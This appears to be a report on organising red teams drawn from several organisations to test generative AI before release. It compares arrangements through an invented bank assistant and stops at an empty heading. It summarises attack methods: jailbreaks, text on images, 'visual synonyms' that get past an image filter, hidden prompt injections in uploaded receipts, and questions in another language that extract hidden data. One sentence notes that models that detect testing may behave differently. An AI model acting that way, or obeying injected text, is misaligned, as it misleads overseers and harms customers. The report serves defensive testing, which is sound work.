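# Red-teaming generative AI before release with a team from several organisations

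## What a red team from several organisations does

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. When the system is a generative AI product, one that produces text, images, sound or actions on request, the team tries to get it to leak private data, give dangerous advice or do something its owner never intended. The testers record what worked so that the weaknesses can be fixed before release. A joint red team draws its members from more than one organisation, or from several departments of one group of companies. Joint teams are useful mainly because many AI products have no single maker. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third offers the product to customers, and each knows things about it that the others don't.

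### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that the US armed forces used it as early as the 1960s for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, against a blue team that represented the United States. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours further back, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In both cases, some of an army's own people play the opponent, because planners tend to miss the flaws in their own plans.

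Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency sent red teams against classified systems. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested extending it to AI, and Microsoft formed its AI Red Team. Members of that team recall in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that they first looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. AI red teaming grew in scale after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within a year, over 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacking conference, including complete novices and children, tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes that event and the US executive order of October 2023, which relied on red-team results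 for federal oversight. The government has since rescinded the order, but AI red teaming continues.

A traditional security team looks for ways to break into a system. A team attacking generative AI also looks for harmful output that people can get without breaking in. Testers don't quite agree on which of these is the real job. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outside firms described their work as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while others compared themselves to content moderators or security guards. A joint team will probably include both kinds of tester, so it helps to agree early on which failures count.

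### A safe model in an unsafe system

The model is the trained program that produces text, images, sound or actions. The system is the model together with the software, data, tools and safeguards around it. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure, such as training the model to refuse, filters, limits on tools, or monitoring. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts a system built on it into use.

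A system can be insecure even when its model behaves well. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a service that used generative AI to process videos and found that it ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file and get the service to send requests to internal machines that outsiders cannot normally reach. The flaw was not in the model, so more refusal training would not have fixed it. The service's owners updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

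Most of the products Microsoft's team tests are composite in this way. Bare models made up only 24% of those it had tested since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were apps and features, plugins, and copilots (assistants that sit inside other software). Conversely, an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product with good filters. The risk also depends on how the model is used, since a mistake in a summary of patients' medical records is much worse than one in a short story.

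So a deployer can't simply adopt the developer's test results as its own. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that companies building on other firms' models often run their own red teams, whatever testing the developer has done. These separate tests matter most where the developer doesn't share its full results.

### The invented bank case

In a hypothetical case, a bank (the deployer) wants to add a customer assistant to its mobile app. A software firm has built the assistant on a language model from another company (the developer). The bank has also hired a testing firm that did not help build the assistant. All four organisations send people to a joint red team.

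The assistant may answer customers' questions about their accounts and the bank's products, read documents that customers upload, such as receipts and letters from shops, and open card disputes. A card dispute is a claim that a card payment was wrong or fraudulent, and the bank may have to refund the payment. The bank plans to release the assistant on Monday 1 March 2027.

Nobody in this invented team could test the assistant well alone. The developer's staff know what they trained the model to refuse. The software firm knows which checks stand between the model and the dispute system, and which ones it left for later. Bank staff know how real customers write when they are angry about a payment, and how fraudsters try to get refunds. The testing firm has no stake in the launch, and its staff have seen other companies' assistants fail.

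### Playing out a risk

To simulate a risk, testers choose a harm that would matter, work out who could cause it, act as that person, and watch what the system does. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the attack, because a tester who starts from a favourite technique may find something that affects no one. Microsoft's team then records who the tester was playing, the techniques they used, the weakness that made those techniques work, and the damage that followed.

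The most obvious role for a tester is a malicious user. This tester may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In the invented bank case, the tester might pose as a customer who wants refunds for purchases he really made, or who wants access to someone else's account. Jailbreaks can also be delivered in images. In a test from before 2025, Microsoft's team found that a model that usually refused a request in text often complied when the same instructions were written on an image. That result doesn't show how current models behave, but an assistant that accepts photographs of receipts still needs the test.

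Testers also play users who mean no harm, such as a customer who uploads the wrong person's letter, or one who asks a vague question about a fee and acts on a false answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when an attacker elicits it, and they complain that most safety research still assumes an attacker. Firms can be liable for this kind of failure. Gillespie and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot.

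An outsider can also attack the system without opening the app. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train it to give some text priority or to flag suspicious passages, but the underlying technology still lacks that distinction. The centre therefore advises developers to treat the system as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real powers whom a stranger can trick into misusing them.

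In the hypothetical bank example, the stranger could run a web shop and send out receipts containing hidden text. An honest customer uploads one to dispute a payment, and the assistant reads it. A tester simulating this has to check the assistant's actions as well as its reply, because a polite and accurate reply can accompany an action the customer never asked for. The tester checks whether the assistant opened a dispute, for how much and against which shop, and whether it passed on account details. The tester also has to repeat the test, since the same input can produce different results on different days.

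### Benchmarks, audits and monitoring

Red teaming is one of several ways to check an AI system, and people confuse them. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, usually with automatic scoring, so that anyone can compare the results. One that the industry group ML Commons released in trial form in 2024 had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teaming results can't be compared in this way, because red teamers change their attacks as they go to focus on whatever seems weak. They can also look for harms that nobody has written a test for yet.

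In a small pilot, the US standards institute NIST (2025) tested applications with fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary use by volunteers, and scored the observed risk out of 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.39. The fixed sets were tiny (five prompts for travel, eight for meals), so the exact scores matter little, but running only one of the tests would have given a rather different picture of the risk than running both. NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it was allowed to give, which is relevant to a bank because an assistant that refuses every request is safe but useless.

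The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines an audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of some normative framework. The invented bank's assistant could pass an audit that checks whether the bank keeps logs and has named a responsible manager, yet still follow instructions in a forged receipt to open disputes. A system could also resist every attack but fail the audit because its owner keeps no proper records.

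*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, explains why tests before release can't replace monitoring once the system is in use. Those tests mostly run in controlled settings, while real customers do things no tester thought of, and the same input may produce a different output next time. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. But by the time monitoring catches a failure, it may already have affected a customer.

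Specialists also separate these activities in written guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes red-team testing from its scope.

### Why bring in outsiders

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) names four purposes for these teams and illustrates them with clear, though now historical, examples.

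One purpose of such a team is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes, unprompted, answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. A second purpose is to stress-test safeguards. Red teamers got around DALL-E's block on sexual images with "visual synonyms" (roughly, innocent words for things that look like the forbidden one), and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Outsiders also bring domain expertise. For the o1 models, OpenAI asked scientists to judge how well the models could draft biological experiment protocols. Finally, outside experts can provide an independent assessment, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

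The independence argument is the weakest of the four when the company under test picks the outsiders, pays them and decides what they may see. It still has some merit. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who test their own firm's products may be unable to refuse the work or raise concerns in public, and outsiders are at least not defending their own product.

Microsoft has since made a stronger case that outside testers bring needed expertise. In July 2024, Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article for Microsoft, reported that the company's AI Red Team spoke 17 languages between them and included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. That is about as broad as an internal team gets. Yet in 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argued that many of the most serious failures require domain knowledge,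 languages and regional understanding that no single internal team can fully replicate. The article, which announces Microsoft's own programme for outside testers, the External Red Team Alliance, argues from experience and gives no count of failures that insiders missed. The argument is still believable, and if even a company of Microsoft's size can't supply all this expertise itself, a bank with a handful of security staff is very unlikely to.

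### What it costs

Of the resources a red team needs, money is the easiest to put a figure on, although no firm publishes its full spending. Ofcom collected figures from the early exercises. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 over the six months before its release in 2023, for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. That amounts to between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees, excluding computing and the staff who ran the exercise. Google's exercises typically lasted between one and a half and three months. A customer assistant at one bank is a much smaller target than GPT-4, but the time needed may not fall as much as the cost, because people from four organisations still have to get access to the system and learn how it works.

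Each outsider who joins a red team makes it harder to keep secrets. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a newly found jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, and that testers with early access to a model may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. They concede that external testing is sometimes impractical for legal or intellectual-property reasons. In a joint red team, the organisations are also exposed to each other. The invented bank has to show a software supplier how its fraud controls work, and the supplier has to let a paid attacker look for embarrassing mistakes in front of its client.

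Decisions also slow down. Suppose the hidden text in the receipt works. The bank could switch off document reading, the software firm could make the customer confirm every dispute before it opens, or the developer could train the model to resist such text. Each organisation will be tempted to think one of the others should make the repair, and a developer with many clients may not retrain a model for one bank by 1 March.

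## Ways to bring the organisations together

The organisation that leads a joint red team usually chooses the targets, pays the outsiders and sees the findings first. Its choices limit what the team can find, so it makes sense to settle who leads before recruiting anyone. Planners can choose from seven common arrangements or combine them.

### Departments of one company

In the simplest arrangement, all the members work in different departments of the same company or group. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) treats this as the normal case. Under its procedure, the manager who provides the system allocates money and staff, and the company asks a third party to plan and run the attacks if it can't spare enough people. This is practical, but it lets the manager whose product is being tested decide how much testing to pay for.

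Salesforce, which sells business software, had its ethics, AI research and offensive security teams run its first AI red-teaming hackathon together. More than 100 employees attacked a version of the company's xGen chat model over several weeks, some online and some in Palo Alto. The findings about that model are now out of date, but Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* is still a useful account of how to run such an event.

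The organisers gave everyone a chat window that needed no programming and logged each prompt and reply automatically. In earlier exercises employees had copied prompts into a spreadsheet, which they disliked. Testers could rewrite the model's default instructions, which a customer normally can't do, and they could stay anonymous. Most of the unconventional attacks came from anonymous testers, presumably because people are bolder when colleagues can't see who typed the prompt. A policy manager and a communications lead were among those who won prizes for the most interesting attacks, so it seems worth inviting people from outside the technical departments.

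The hackathon produced thousands of prompts and replies. Salesforce sorted them by type of harm and calculated the attack success rate for each type, meaning the share of attempts that produced the defined violation. It also looked for over-refusal, meaning refusals of legitimate requests. The live scores need some caution because testers reported their own successes and competed for a prize for the most. The data were still good enough to use in safety training for several xGen models and to improve a prompt injection detector. Salesforce's main advice is to build the tools for analysing the results before the event, because otherwise the model may have changed by the time its builders learn what was wrong with the old version.

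Employees are good at finding failures that matter in their own line of business. Salesforce asked its testers to try to extract customer data and to get the model to disparage the company, attacks an outsider might not have thought of. But colleagues also share blind spots, and they have full access only to models their employer owns. Salesforce's researchers could retrain xGen because the company had trained it, but a bank that uses someone else's model can't do that, however many departments take part. The hackathon also tested only a chat model, not a whole product. Salesforce left attacks on combinations of models and guardrails, and on agents that use tools, for later.

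### A developer and invited experts

A developer that lacks expertise in an area can invite outsiders who have it. The developer leads, pays for their time and decides which version of the model they see. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model should be able to do. The invited experts then narrow or widen those priorities. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, experience of misinformation and bias mattered more.

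The team can be given access to anything from an early model without safeguards to the finished product. Early access lets the team find out what the model is capable of while there is still time to change the training, but some of the findings will be obsolete by the release.

Invited experts are most useful for finding dangers that an ordinary tester wouldn't recognise. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a frightening answer about a toxin would work. Experts are much less useful for finding failures that arise when another organisation builds the model into its own systems, since someone who tests it in the developer's interface will never see how a bank has connected it to a dispute system. Experts and developers may also disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues admit this, and in their account the company's own policies determine which outputs are violations.

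### A deployer and a testing firm

In one arrangement, the deployer leads and pays, and a specialist firm carries out most of the attacks. Singapore has run a scheme that pairs deployers with testing firms. The firm normally works on a copy of the product with made-up accounts, and the deployer can show it the logs, the connected tools and the instructions that the model receives. The deployer can't show the firm how the developer trained the model, or provide a version without safeguards, unless the developer agrees to join.

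This arrangement works well for finding the failures that matter most in a finished product, such as hidden instructions in an uploaded document or a tool that does more than the user asked. But the testing firm may know very little about the deployer's business, and will probably miss a harm such as a new type of refund fraud if nobody explains how refunds work. When an attack succeeds because of something inside the model, the firm can report that it worked but often can't find out why.

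Payment also creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be gentle. Developers who hire outside assessors have the same problem. In December 2026 the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An audit differs from red teaming, but in both cases the company under examination hires the examiner. A deployer can reduce the problem by paying a fixed fee regardless of the results, and by agreeing in advance that the firm's full report will go to someone other than the product's manager.

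### Developers testing each other's models

Two developers can also each lead the tests of the other's model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Each can pay its own staff, so neither needs to pay the other. The testers usually reach the model through a programming interface, and the model's developer may switch off some safeguards for the tests. The testers already have tools for finding the failures typical of large models, and they know where their own models went wrong.

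When two competing developers test each other's models, their incentives are mixed. Each would like to find an embarrassing flaw in the other's model but knows that its own will be tested too, so both may prefer to publish only mild criticism. Neither will learn much about the products that other companies have built on the models. The arrangement also excludes nearly all other organisations, such as banks and hospitals, because they have no model to offer in exchange.

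### A government institute and a developer

Some tests need knowledge that companies don't have, and some of that knowledge they are not allowed to have. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that specialists from across the government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings.

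Few other outsiders get this much access. With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure what a model could do for an attacker who had defeated them. This test doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so the institute also needs the version that the public will use. Any improvements the developer makes after either test are voluntary.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's new agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop shared methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial tests, which look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. It will work with the UK institute to study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how conversational systems affect people in sensitive situations. The agreements include tests of Microsoft's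 most advanced models, but much of the work is research on how to test. Customers shouldn't conclude that either body has examined a particular Microsoft product.

Microsoft argues that tests for national security risks have to involve governments, because only government institutes and the agencies they work with have the necessary expertise. This is convincing for chemical weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, but not at all for everyday matters such as card refunds. Most deployers will never work with CAISI's evaluators. CAISI has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

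A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it is subject to politics. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* relayed a report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that US developers keep unreleased models from the British institute. While that request stood, a developer's willingness to cooperate had not been enough. A month later, the Associated Press, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported concerns about the US centre's independence after a White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Outsiders also can't easily check the terms, because the White House had still not released its voluntary framework for testing advanced models when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

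### Standing networks, and research grants that resemble them

A developer that tests often can keep a list of outside testers and call on them as needed. OpenAI recruited such a network in 2023 and has since closed applications. Members could be individual experts, research institutions or civil society groups. Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network* put the commitment at as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI pays members for their time on a project and binds them with a non-disclosure agreement. It chooses the members who fit each project, so many will not take part in a given test.

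A network lets the developer find testers quickly. When a new model turns out to be unexpectedly good at Swahili or tax law, for example, the developer can ask someone who has already signed the paperwork. But nobody can learn a complicated product in five hours, so a network is better for filling a gap in language or specialist knowledge than for attacking a whole system over several weeks. It needs a core team to do that longer work.

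Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, includes a network of this type. Microsoft is building a pool of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can take part directly in red teaming, in areas its own staff don't fully cover. Separately, the alliance includes unrestricted gifts that Microsoft has made to 18 university labs on six continents, for research they were already doing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes both parts.

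Microsoft deliberately attached no product requirements or deliverables to its gifts to the Alliance's labs, so a lab could spend the money on research without ever testing a Microsoft product. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 towards its work on the longer-term effects of very capable AI systems. The University of Washington received the same amount for research in AI safety and related fields. If all 18 labs got that much, the gifts came to $450,000. The lack of conditions is good for research, but for a planner who wants to find flaws before a launch, the Alliance's pool of specialists is the more useful part to copy. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the pool's size or report anything it has found, so there is no evidence yet about how well it works.

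The gifts also illustrate how small the field is. Pistorius (2026) explains in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that Tseng, the recipient at Washington, had just finished a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's work on AI safety. This is no reason to doubt her research, but anyone looking for qualified testers with no ties to a large developer may find few.

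### Open contests

In a contest, the company that owns the product sets the rules and pays for results, and almost anyone can take part. Microsoft launched the Zero Day Quest in November 2024 for security researchers to look for flaws in its products (Microsoft, 2024). It doubled its usual rewards for AI flaws and gave participants direct access to its AI engineers and its AI Red Team. Microsoft paid out $1.6 million in that edition. For the next one it offered up to $5 million, with submissions from August to October 2025 and a live event planned for spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities*. A company that uses this format won't know the total cost until researchers submit the flaws they find.

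Contestants mostly get the same access as any customer. They are good at finding technical flaws that they can demonstrate and a judge can verify, and a large crowd will try things that a small team would never get round to. But they are bad at finding harms that carry no prize, such as a vague answer that leads an honest customer to pay the wrong fee. A contest is also hard to hold before release, because it shows an unfinished product to competitors and criminals.

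### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises also bring firms and public bodies together around an imagined attack. Participants sit in a room and talk through what each of them would do, but unlike a joint red team, they don't attack a real system.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises on AI with industry. The first, in 2024, lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and IBM, and from public bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA simulated a security incident in a system that used AI, and the participants worked through how they would respond and what they would tell each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for sharing information about such incidents. About 150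 specialists took part in the two exercises, and CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* all concern information sharing and response, not finding new weaknesses. A tabletop exercise therefore can't replace a red team, but it covers what people do after an attack has succeeded, which a red team usually leaves out. A red team's finding gives participants a realistic emergency to rehearse, and during the rehearsal they may discover that nobody keeps the logs the red team had assumed were there.

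Lucas, a participant who was impressed by the event but sceptical about its premise, argues in *Thoughts* that "information sharing" is too broad a goal. Such a group can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and the company may not want to tell one of them what it can safely tell another. Lucas suspects that firms stay quiet because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, not because they lack a channel. The same is probably true of joint red teams.

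### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who leads | Who pays | Usual access | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments of one company | The product's manager, or a safety or security team | The company | Everything the company owns | Failures in its own line of business | Shared blind spots and flaws in suppliers' parts |
| Developer and invited experts | Developer | Developer | Whatever version the developer chooses | Dangers that only a specialist recognises | Failures in products that others build |
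| Deployer and testing firm | Deployer | Deployer | The whole product, but the model only from outside | Hidden instructions, misused tools, faulty connections | Causes inside the model, and business harms that nobody explained |
| Developers testing each other | Each leads the tests of the other's model | Each pays its own staff | The model, through a programming interface | Failures typical of large models | Failures in finished products |
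| Government institute and developer | The institute, by agreement | The government, for its own evaluators | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | National security risks | Everyday harm to customers |
| Standing network | Usually a developer | The developer, per project | Set for each project | Gaps in language, region or specialist knowledge | Problems that take weeks to find |
| Open contest | The product's owner | The owner, through prizes | Mostly what any customer gets | Technical flaws that are easy to prove | Harms without a prize, and flaws in unreleased products |

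### The choice in the invented bank case

The invented bank, as the deployer, pairs with a testing firm and adds people from the software firm and the developer. The bank leads because it decides whether to launch, and because it would have to refund the money and answer to customers if the assistant opened false disputes. If the software firm led, it would be checking its own work. The developer is less suited to lead because it has many other clients and knows little about card disputes.

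The bank pays the testing firm a fixed fee, whatever the firm finds, and the other two companies pay their own staff. The developer's staff cover the main weakness of the pairing. If the model follows hidden text in a receipt, they can investigate why and judge whether retraining is realistic before 1 March. The bank also brings in its fraud and complaints departments.

The bank decides against holding a contest for now, since that would let fraudsters practise on the assistant before the bank had fixed anything. It may hold one after the launch. It doesn't approach a government institute, because refund fraud at one bank is not a national security risk. Building a standing network would take too long for a single product, although the testing firm may know a specialist or two it can call.

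The bank adds a tabletop exercise, which takes half a day in February. CISA (2024) publishes a ready-made package for financial firms, and the bank rewrites it around an AI failure. In the scenario, fraudsters have used forged receipts to open 300 disputes overnight, and the four organisations have to work out who switches off document reading, who stops the refunds and who writes to the customers. If the exercise shows that the software firm has nobody on call at three in the morning, there are still a few weeks to arrange cover.

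## Choosing the people and dividing the work

Once the organisations know who leads, they have to divide the work. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes the main roles in version 1.10 of its guide (March 2025). These roles cover most of the work, but a joint red team has to adapt them because the guide is written for a single company.

### The roles in the Japanese guide

The attack planner does the most work. This person or small group works out how somebody could attack the system, carries out the attacks and reports what happened. The institute asks for someone who knows about attack methods, real incidents and defences, and who has the technical skill to carry out attacks. The planner should also behave ethically and be able to talk to people outside the security department.

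Experts in the field of use know the work that the system supports. For a medical system, they would be doctors, nurses, pharmacists and lawyers who know medical law. The system's manager is in charge of building it and offering it to users. Risk managers handle risks to the whole organisation, including those that have little to do with computers. An executive takes responsibility for the exercise, since somebody senior has to decide how much to spend on it and on fixing the problems it finds. If the AI connects to other systems, the team also needs somebody who knows those connections.

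The guide's procedure has 15 steps, grouped into preparation, attack and repair. During preparation, the manager or the security department proposes the exercise, and senior management decides whether to hold it. The manager then provides the resources and a place to test. The attack planner studies diagrams of the system and finds out which safeguards it has. The team also agrees when to stop and whom to tell if something breaks.

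In the attack stage, the planner first tells the others which parts of the system look weak and how someone might attack them. Data scientists and IT staff judge whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread. The manager, the field experts and the risk managers then estimate the harm to the business. The institute gives the example of a model that writes commands for another program to execute. The planner points out that an attacker could insert a command, the technical staff see that this could shut down the whole system, and the business side adds that a shutdown would mean lost sales, a damaged reputation and possibly a lawsuit from shareholders. It takes all three groups to trace the attack from the weakness to these losses. The planner then leads the attacks, keeps the records, and tells everyone when the attacks are over so that they can close the temporary accounts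 and switch the defences back on.

Afterwards the planner writes a report and checks the facts with the manager. The manager uses this report to write a final one, adding the effect on the business and possible fixes. The manager also draws up an improvement plan with the security and risk staff. Senior management approves the plan and reviews progress at later meetings.

### Why the attack planner must be independent

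The institute insists that the attack planner be independent of the system's manager. The manager has a release date to meet, and every serious finding could delay it, so a planner who reports to that manager has a good reason to choose easy tests.

Managers do sometimes interfere with red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China for their paper *Organization Matters*. On the fifth day of testing, one tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system and to make it produce false reports of disasters. The leadership first thought the false reports might be good for promotion on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

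Independence also helps testers think of different attacks. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

The manager should still be involved, because he or she knows how the system works, can tell a real flaw from a badly configured test, and will have to organise the repairs. The institute therefore wants the manager to take an "appropriate" part in deciding the scope and length of the exercise, but does not define the term. One workable rule is that the manager may add tests, correct facts and warn of damage, but only the executive may remove a test.

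Under the guide, the manager writes the final report, and it goes to senior management "if necessary". Even if the planner is independent, an alarming finding may reach senior management in a milder form, or not at all. This is another reason to send the planner's full report directly to the executive as well.

A joint red team faces a further problem because the system can have several managers. In the invented bank case, the bank's head of mobile banking offers the assistant to customers, and a project lead at the software firm is in charge of building it. Both want the launch to go ahead, so the planner shouldn't report to either of them.

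### Matching the people to the risks

Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing by asking what the risk is, who would suffer from it, and who or what would cause it. The answers largely determine whom to recruit, which is why OpenAI chose different people for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. A chemist can help judge whether a general language model would assist dangerous laboratory work, but has no special skill at spotting images that would mislead voters.

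OpenAI also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. A team of ten can't include every type of user, and doesn't need to. These characteristics matter most where the harm depends on them, as with an insult that only speakers of one language would recognise. Some areas may not need human testers if a trustworthy benchmark already covers them.

The team also needs expertise to judge the answers it gets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that untrained raters gave harm scores as much as 100 points apart to prompts that had the same dangerous content in different words. They seem to have reacted to the wording rather than the danger. The paper suggests comparing such ratings with those of experts to identify the material that ordinary raters can't judge. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, judges will need to know more and more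 to recognise a dangerous answer.

In the invented bank case, the team needs a security tester who has worked on prompt injection to test for hidden instructions in receipts, and someone from the bank's fraud department to test for false refund claims. Testing for misleading answers about fees requires people who don't know the right answer, which rules out nearly everyone who works at the bank. About a tenth of the bank's customers write to it in Polish, so at least one tester should write in Polish too.

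### Does the make-up of the team change what it finds?

A more varied team plausibly finds more problems, as most people who write about red teaming think, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect for such a common view.

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a challenge that used testers' backgrounds to find cultural bias in four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the method. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and 308 more people from seven countries took part online. Each country's team tested three of the models, under code names, in English and in a regional language. IMDA told the testers to write as ordinary users, not attackers.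 Testers got three points for producing a biased answer with one prompt, two for using two prompts and one for using three.

Before the event, IMDA held workshops to find out which biases mattered in each country. It gave the experts a list of nine categories, with an American benchmark as a reference. The Indian experts put caste first, although it wasn't on the list. The South Koreans added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to be against the young. This is the best evidence in the report that the choice of people matters, because a team without Indian members could have covered all nine categories without ever testing for caste.

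An outsider would also have missed some of the failures. A Thai tester gave one model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom describes someone clever and experienced. In another test, a model had to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester recognised as local stereotypes.

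At the event in Singapore, the testers flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. They accepted 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. The online testers flagged another 3,104, of which annotators accepted 1,887. IMDA calls these percentages success rates, but they leave out the attempts that the testers didn't flag, so they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense.

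IMDA takes the gap between English and the regional languages as a sign that safeguards were weaker outside English, but some of the gap may come from stricter or more lenient judges. Staff connected to IMDA scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for its regional language. The testers were also better at some languages than others, and wrote different prompts for each model. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and IMDA suspects that the model may simply have picked whichever came first. The models are now old. More importantly, no team of outsiders attempted the same task, so the challenge can't show how much the testers' backgrounds contributed.

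A second challenge avoided some of the trouble with judges. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 people from 14 countries tried to get protected data out of simulated apps. Testers succeeded if they obtained a particular piece of hidden text, so nobody had to decide what counted as harmful. One participant spent more than an hour and used 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but got it immediately from the same app with a simple question in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one app and may be an extreme case, but it is a good reason for a planner to test every language that customers will use, since the extra test could take only a few minutes.

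Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied a smaller group more closely. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, who often face prejudice about their education. After 20 minutes of training, each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded. Many participants drew on their own experiences. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and turned this into a scene for the chatbot to act out.

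The participants did not need technical expertise. Most got stuck at first but improved quickly after their first success, with the help of a few optional templates. This is encouraging for deployers because it suggests that ordinary customers could become useful testers in an afternoon. But the participants themselves rated how harmful the answers were, and the study had no comparison group, such as graduates from Seoul. Those graduates might have succeeded just as often, though perhaps with less realistic scenes.

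Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which members of the group under attack rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. So there is decent evidence that background changes what people recognise as harm, and the Singapore workshops suggest that it changes what they look for. The evidence that a mixed team finds more flaws overall is much weaker. To test that properly, researchers would have to give a mixed team and an equally skilled uniform team the same system and the same time, and have judges score the results without knowing which team produced them. None of these studies did this. A planner should therefore choose people for what they are likely to notice, and not assume that variety in itself will improve the results.

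### What gets in the testers' way

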